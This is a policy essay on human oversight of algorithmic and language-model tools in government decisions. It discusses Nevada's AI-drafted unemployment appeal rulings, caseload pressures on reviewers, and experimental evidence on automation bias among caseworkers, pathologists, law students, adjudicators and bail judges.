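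Adé's lawyer believes the model invented the duties, though somebody may have mixed up two files. Either way, an officer who had compared the letter with her application would have seen the mistake, so the verification was nominal at best. Adé could spot the error because she knew her own job. An applicant would find it much harder to spot a model's plausible but unfair reading of a bank statement.

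### Nevada's draft rulings

Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) pays unemployment benefits. Someone who disagrees with its decision can appeal to a referee, a state employee who hears the witnesses and writes a ruling. During the pandemic, weekly claims rose from about 20,000 to 200,000, and the agency built up a backlog of more than 40,000 appeals.

The agency responded with a system built with Google. Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* describes the plan as of 2024. A language model receives the hearing transcript and the documents, looks up Nevada's unemployment law and earlier appeals, and drafts a ruling to approve, deny or modify the claim. The referee signs the draft if they agree with it. If they disagree and revise it, the agency investigates the discrepancy. Officials expected the system to cut the time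 for a task from an average of three hours to as little as five minutes.

A Nevada referee is in a much better position to review AI output than a Canadian visa officer. She has heard the witnesses, so she can check a draft against what she remembers, and she has the authority to change it.

Accounts conflict on whether the system is in use. In May 2025 the agency's technology chief, Carl Stanfield, spoke as if referees were already using it. He said in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) that the model took two minutes to draft a decision and the referee "another three to five" to check it. Later that year the agency claimed in an award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, 2025), that turnaround times had fallen by up to 75 per cent, the same fourfold improvement Route Fifty had reported.

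Yet in March 2026 the launch was still a few weeks away and the agency was testing the system on old appeals, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The system had sometimes cited the wrong law and missed documents. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said that both faults had been fixed but that accuracy was "taking a lot longer than we thought". The 2025 figures therefore probably came from tests or a limited pilot. A later opinion piece in the same outlet, *Wrong answers, faster*, describes the tool as rolled out. The agency doesn't appear to have published live-case figures on errors or on how often referees disagree with the tool.

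The tool can't have done much to clear the backlog either. Sewell told Gizmodo in 2024 that the backlog had already fallen below 5,000, and the opinion piece gives a figure of over 10,000 for that summer. On either figure, most of the reduction came before the state approved the contract with Google in August 2024.

### What it costs to disagree

A referee who agrees with a draft has to read and sign it, but one who disagrees has to rewrite it, which may mean going back through the transcript and finding the right law. She then has to deal with an investigation into why she and the model differed. The agency has good reason to investigate, because it needs to know when the model is wrong. But if it investigates only disagreements, referees can avoid an investigation by signing.

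The contract requires state workers to judge the system's decision correct at least nine times out of ten. Suppose a referee has 15 hours a week for written decisions, one draft in ten is wrong, and she recognises every wrong draft. Reading and signing a correct draft takes her 10 minutes, the low end of the agency's 2026 estimate for review. Rewriting a wrong one and answering the inquiry takes two hours.

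| Decisions expected each week | Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts she has time to rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 | 2 |
| 70 | 7 | 1 |
| 80 | 8 | 0 |

Her legal authority is the same in every row, and she knows which drafts are wrong. But at 80 decisions a week, she can't correct any of them without missing her target. If she corrects none, her manager would see only that she agreed with the model every time. In practice she would probably compromise, for example by changing a sentence but not the result, or by reading less closely so that she noticed fewer mistakes.

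A more accurate model would help. If only one draft in a hundred were wrong, a referee with 70 decisions a week would see fewer than one bad draft a week on average and would have time to rewrite it. The agency could also make disagreeing less work by having a colleague or the model prepare the revised draft once the referee has decided the result. If the agency investigated a random sample of signed drafts, referees could no longer be sure of avoiding scrutiny by agreeing with the model. The agency would also find mistakes that both the model and the referee missed.

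The project costs $2.6 million in total and the agency's director has championed it, which adds to the pressure. The opinion piece, by the human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll, argues that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts becomes "the bottleneck". He offers no evidence about particular referees, but his prediction is reasonable for any office that measures speed but not errors.

A claimant who suspects that a referee signed a decision without thinking would have trouble proving it. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer with Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. If the model's draft includes testimony that a witness never gave and the referee signs it, the error becomes the referee's finding, and a court may not be able to overturn it.

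### Whether the saved time goes to hard cases

The agency replies that the tool frees referees for work that needs a person, such as judging whether a witness is credible. Faster rulings also matter a great deal to someone with no income. If drafting takes five minutes and review takes 10 to 30, a ruling that used to take three hours takes 35 minutes at most, and the referee can spend all 30 minutes of review on the evidence she heard. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services therefore went too far in telling Gizmodo that the time savings appear only "if the review is very cursory".

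But the agency's own figures suggest that most of the time saved comes from hard cases. Stanfield said that a very simple determination takes a referee about 15 minutes to write, while one with several witnesses and many documents can take a day. Since review takes 10 to 30 minutes, the tool saves little or no time on the simple ruling and most of a day on the complicated one. Cutting the time spent typing and looking up statutes does no harm, but some of the saved time was spent thinking. A referee who has to write out why she disbelieved a witness may discover that her explanation doesn't hold up.

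The agency could show that it has used the saved time well by publishing how long referees spent on complicated appeals before and after the change, including time spent going back to the transcript. It would also have to publish how many decisions it expects from each referee, because the tool frees no time if rulings take a quarter as long but each referee has to produce four times as many. Nevada's backlog is mostly gone, so the agency has less reason to raise its targets than it had in 2023, and this is a good time to check whether it is using the saved time well.

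The rate at which claimants and employers win further appeals would also be useful, though it would not reflect errors that a court has to accept as findings of fact. The award entry lists consistency and equity as "Significantly Improved" but gives no figure for either. Consistency alone would be weak evidence, since referees who signed every draft would also be very consistent.

Amy Perez, who worked on modernising unemployment systems in Colorado and at the US Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that the project could be worthwhile if claimants got paid faster, the agency watched closely for invented content, and referees had the time and support to review cases thoroughly. The agency can pay claimants faster, and advertise that, without giving referees that time and support.

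## How people behave when they review algorithmic advice

Courts rarely learn how often officials such as Nevada's referees correct a wrong draft. Researchers can measure this by giving reviewers bad advice and counting how many notice. Their studies also help show whether authority, information, time and a manageable workload change what reviewers do.

### Green's case against human oversight policies

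*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress that an official keeps discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Under those seven, reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and consider all the relevant information.

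Green argued that people can't provide the oversight that human-review policies require. He cited experiments in which people followed bad recommendations and rejected good ones, and others in which training reduced automation bias but didn't remove it. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes.

Green argued that policies requiring human oversight legitimise flawed tools and shift blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green wanted agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and win public approval before using it.

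Green argues that a tool that needs frequent overrides should be improved or dropped. That is sensible for a system that is wrong 96 per cent of the time. It is less convincing for one that is usually right but ignores some circumstances, if officials actually notice them. Most of the evidence on language models was published after his article.

### When the advice is wrong

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 multiple-choice questions each about California's food stamp rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance so they could vary the share of correct ones from 53 to 100 per cent.

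Caseworkers who worked alone got 49 per cent of the questions right. Those with the least accurate chatbots got 57 per cent, and those with the most accurate got 76 per cent. The researchers then looked at 35 questions for which at least some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion.

| Share answered correctly | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 75% | 85% | 30% |
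| Medium questions | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard questions | 22% | 68% | 13% |

On easy questions, correct advice raised the caseworkers' accuracy by about 10 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 45. On those figures, a chatbot has to be right more than four times in five to help with easy questions, but only about one time in six to help with hard ones. Wrong advice lowered accuracy most on easy questions, where an official might expect to catch mistakes. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the exact figures are uncertain.

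The caseworkers' impression of their chatbot's accuracy was almost unrelated to its real accuracy. They said they followed it about 70 per cent of the time, whether it was good or bad, so they also rejected a lot of good advice. Even with a perfect chatbot, they got only 65 per cent of the hard questions right. They may use such tools even less at work. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use tended to decline during a 14-week pilot of a caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles.

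In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI estimate in front of them. Their estimates improved overall. But in 7 per cent of the second-round estimates, an expert who had been right the first time gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI.

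The 7 per cent is a share of all the second-round estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the risk when the AI is wrong must be higher. But nobody repeated the task without AI, so some experts may have changed their answers simply because judging tissue by eye is difficult.

### Information the reviewer can check

The Los Angeles caseworkers couldn't easily check a suggestion, because the researchers had asked them not to use Google or other tools. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), reviewers received the evidence along with the advice. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit, in this case usually a person whose debt a company has bought. For each case, a language-model assistant marked seven legal requirements as satisfied or not and quoted the passages it relied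 on, which the reviewer could open in the original document.

Researchers randomly chose which of 66 law students would have an AI assistant. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 real cases. On the average requirement, students with the assistant were right about 5 percentage points more often and took about 13 seconds (26 per cent) less. When a company had asked for more money than it could claim, students with the assistant objected in 94 per cent of reviews, compared with 61 per cent for students working alone, but each group had only 18 such reviews.

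Students who used the assistant caught most of its mistakes. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without it got right, but its correct recommendations helped them more than these errors hurt them.

The experiment doesn't show how much the quotations helped, because no group saw the recommendations without them. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people relied less on wrong advice if the explanation let them verify the answer, but tended to rely on it more if the explanation described how the model supposedly reasoned. Green reported similar results, including experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

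Information therefore has the best experimental support of the four conditions, provided that the reviewer can compare it with the file. A fluent explanation of why a claimant doesn't qualify could make an officer less careful, whereas a link to the relevant page of the medical report gives her something to check. The evidence is weaker when no document contains the answer, as with a prediction that someone will reoffend.

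An office could also ask officials to make up their own minds before they see the advice. Green cited experiments in which this improved people's use of algorithms, and considered the idea promising but in need of more research. The more recent trials described here didn't test it. The pathology experts made their own estimates first, but at least two weeks earlier, and they gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own in their final estimates.

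### Time and caseload

Rosbach and colleagues put the experts under time pressure for half of the images. Wrong advice didn't overturn correct answers more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger, and the experts relied more on the AI. If everyone completed all 20 images, the 7 per cent amounts to about 40 estimates, so the comparison of errors made with and without time pressure rests on very few cases. Experts with more years of experience relied on the AI less.

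The evidence about review time from the Los Angeles court is less controlled. According to Worledge and colleagues, its staff attorneys spend an estimated four minutes on each default judgment request, and a case file averages about 55 pages. That is a little over four seconds a page, about the same as in the visa cancellations that Australian judges set aside in *Carrascalao* and *Chetcuti* (2019). The court had granted all 92 requests in one of the researchers' samples, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment.

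The law students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Even without AI, they rejected 73 per cent of the cases with such defects, though that figure covers only 11 reviews. The students differed from the court's attorneys in too many ways for this to prove that time was the reason, but it suggests that a court could catch many more errors by giving its staff a checklist and a few more minutes per case.

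*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with eight of Colorado's unemployment adjudicators. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an adjudicator sends them follow-up questions. In some weeks the adjudicators had a language model to suggest topics and draft the questions, and in other weeks they worked without it. They drafted questions for 200 past claims, with several adjudicators working on each claim, and the agency's quality reviewers compared the drafts without knowing who had written them.

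All eight adjudicators called the tool useful. But it saved an average of only four seconds a draft, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the reviewers saw no clear improvement in quality. On complicated claims, editing took up the time the adjudicators saved on drafting.

The reviewers also compared the adjudicators' unaided drafts with the questions the agency had originally sent. They preferred the new drafts 56 per cent of the time and the originals 26 per cent. The adjudicators in the trial may have been better than average, or more careful because researchers were watching, but they also had no backlog. An agency that compares AI-assisted work in a quiet trial with its ordinary work under pressure may therefore credit the software with improvements that come from having enough time. Nevada's comparison of AI-assisted rulings with its old three-hour average could mislead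 in the same way.

None of these trials varied the number of cases a reviewer had to finish in a day, so workload has the least direct evidence of the four conditions. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) provides related evidence from the records of homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers place people in emergency shelter or in scarcer, more stable transitional housing. When people left one of these services, caseworkers became more likely to depart from the usual assignment to fill the free places. They also departed from it more often on Mondays and early in the financial year.

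The researchers inferred the usual assignment from past data, so these caseworkers weren't necessarily rejecting a recommendation they saw on a screen. Staffing patterns could also explain the Monday results. Still, if an official accepts a program's recommendation because there is no bed to offer instead, giving her more time won't change her decision.

### Judges who override bail recommendations

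In many American courts, judges deciding whether to release someone before trial see an algorithm's estimate of the risk that the person will miss court or be arrested again, and they can override its recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether judges' overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city improved decisions.

A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply because she detains more people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70 of every 100 defendants, they compared her decisions with releasing the 70 whom the algorithm scored as least risky. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, but the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants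 whom other judges had released.

Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than chance. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money problems, which the algorithm didn't consider. The less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Their records showed that they also gave too much weight to things like an out-of-state address, and detained more low-risk people after hearing a shocking case about somebody else.

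Reviewers can also add bias when they override an algorithm. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on judges and risk scores, including a study of sentencing in Virginia. When judges there departed from the algorithm's advice, a defendant's age, marital status and employment were linked to more lenient sentences, but Black defendants got longer ones.

Algorithms don't always do better than judges, however. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss research on the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used bail tool, in which the tool wrongly classified more defendants than judges did working alone and was needlessly harsh. In the first randomised field trial of such a tool, covering 1,891 cases, judges followed its recommendations about 70 per cent of the time, and their error rates were no different from those of judges who hadn't seen the recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi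 found little sign that judges defer to risk scores too readily, and the Virginia algorithm's influence faded over time. Most of these studies cover simple scoring formulas in a few American courts.

These studies give little reason to think that authority to override an algorithm makes decisions more accurate, because most judges who had it used it badly. But an official without that authority can't correct any errors, even if she is in the 10 per cent who would use it well.

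Legal authority to override a recommendation also doesn't make overriding easy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides*, explains that the judges' decisions changed even though the algorithm's predictions hadn't. Albright thinks the recommendations changed the consequences judges could face for certain decisions. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the decision may be easier to defend if the algorithm had recommended release.

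Public pressure also affects whether reviewers follow algorithmic advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, although their legal powers stayed the same. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed.

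### What an official learns from talking to people

The bail research suggests overrides help when the official knows something relevant that the algorithm doesn't. College advisers often have such knowledge because they meet their students. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied a program at Georgia State University in which software flagged students at risk of falling behind and advisers decided what to do. In the original randomised trial, 520 students got this intensive advising and 517 got the standard kind. After six years, the graduation rate was 7 per cent higher in the intensive group.

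Five advisers held 5,269 meetings with the first group and recorded which of 20 kinds of help they gave, such as changing a schedule or arranging career counselling. The researchers tested whether those choices were related to how the students later did, after accounting for the data available to an algorithm. If they were, the advisers had probably used information the algorithm didn't have. The researchers found this relationship for five kinds of help, so the advisers plausibly used such information to target about two in three of their interventions. The advisers' notes mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances.

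The test can't prove expertise, because advisers might choose well-targeted help that makes no difference, and because the researchers didn't have the software's actual predictions. Georgia State was also the only one of 11 institutions in the wider trial with significant gains. But the result explains why an aged care assessor or a Nevada referee, who has heard the person's account, might add more than an officer who sees only a score.

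### How far volunteers resemble officials

Many experiments on automation bias use participants recruited online. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. These participants often had to judge things they knew nothing about, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Researchers found much weaker automation bias, or none, among experts doing tasks close to their real jobs.

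This suggests that the online experiments exaggerate the problem for conscientious professionals. But Mechanical Turk workers earn more by finishing more tasks, so they have a reason to hurry. In that respect, they may resemble a benefits officer who must clear two hundred files by the end of the day more than a pathologist in a careful experiment does.

The recent trials have the opposite weakness. Colorado's adjudicators were real officials, but they worked on old claims without a backlog. The law students had more than twice as long as the court's attorneys, no experience of the job, and no manager who would notice if they kept disagreeing with the assistant. The Los Angeles caseworkers had an average of four years' experience, but they advise applicants and don't decide claims. Over a third of them failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions carefully, but the researchers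 kept them in the main results because busy caseworkers are often distracted too.

The bail studies cover real decisions, so they are better evidence of how officials behave at work. They are weaker evidence of how officials review text from language models, since a judge gets a risk score to weigh, while an officer who receives a finished letter can send it without writing anything.

### Accuracy and individual consideration

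A lawyer could answer that courts don't review whether human involvement makes decisions more accurate on average. An official with statutory discretion must consider the individual case, even if a program would usually predict better. Green criticized oversight policies but accepted the philosophical argument that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision involves ethics and context.

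This reply doesn't help the bail judges much, because the law in their city required them to consider only the risk of misconduct, which is what the algorithm predicted and the researchers measured. It is stronger where the statute includes other considerations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a sentencing judge also considers punishment and deterrence, so a sentence that looks like a bad prediction may reflect something the algorithm wasn't predicting. Similarly, a tax officer might waive interest for a bereaved taxpayer who could easily pay it. Measured against a model trained to predict who will pay, the waiver would look like a mistake, although the law may allow it.

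A claimant gains little if an official considers her case individually but decides it wrongly, and an override based on race would be unlawful as well as inaccurate. The duty to consider a case doesn't require an official to override the score, just as the Board of Trade in *British Oxygen* could listen to an applicant and still refuse. An officer has used her discretion if she reads a letter from the claimant's doctor, weighs it against the score and then follows the score.

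The evidence is mostly against overriding an algorithm's recommendation on a hunch. An agency could ask officials who depart from a recommendation to write down what they knew that the algorithm didn't. Banning all other overrides would be legally risky, because officials may also weigh a known fact differently, and a ban could fetter their discretion. Asking for reasons only when officials disagree would make it easier to agree, as Nevada's investigations do. The agency could avoid this by also asking officials who agree to name the document in the file that best supports the recommendation.
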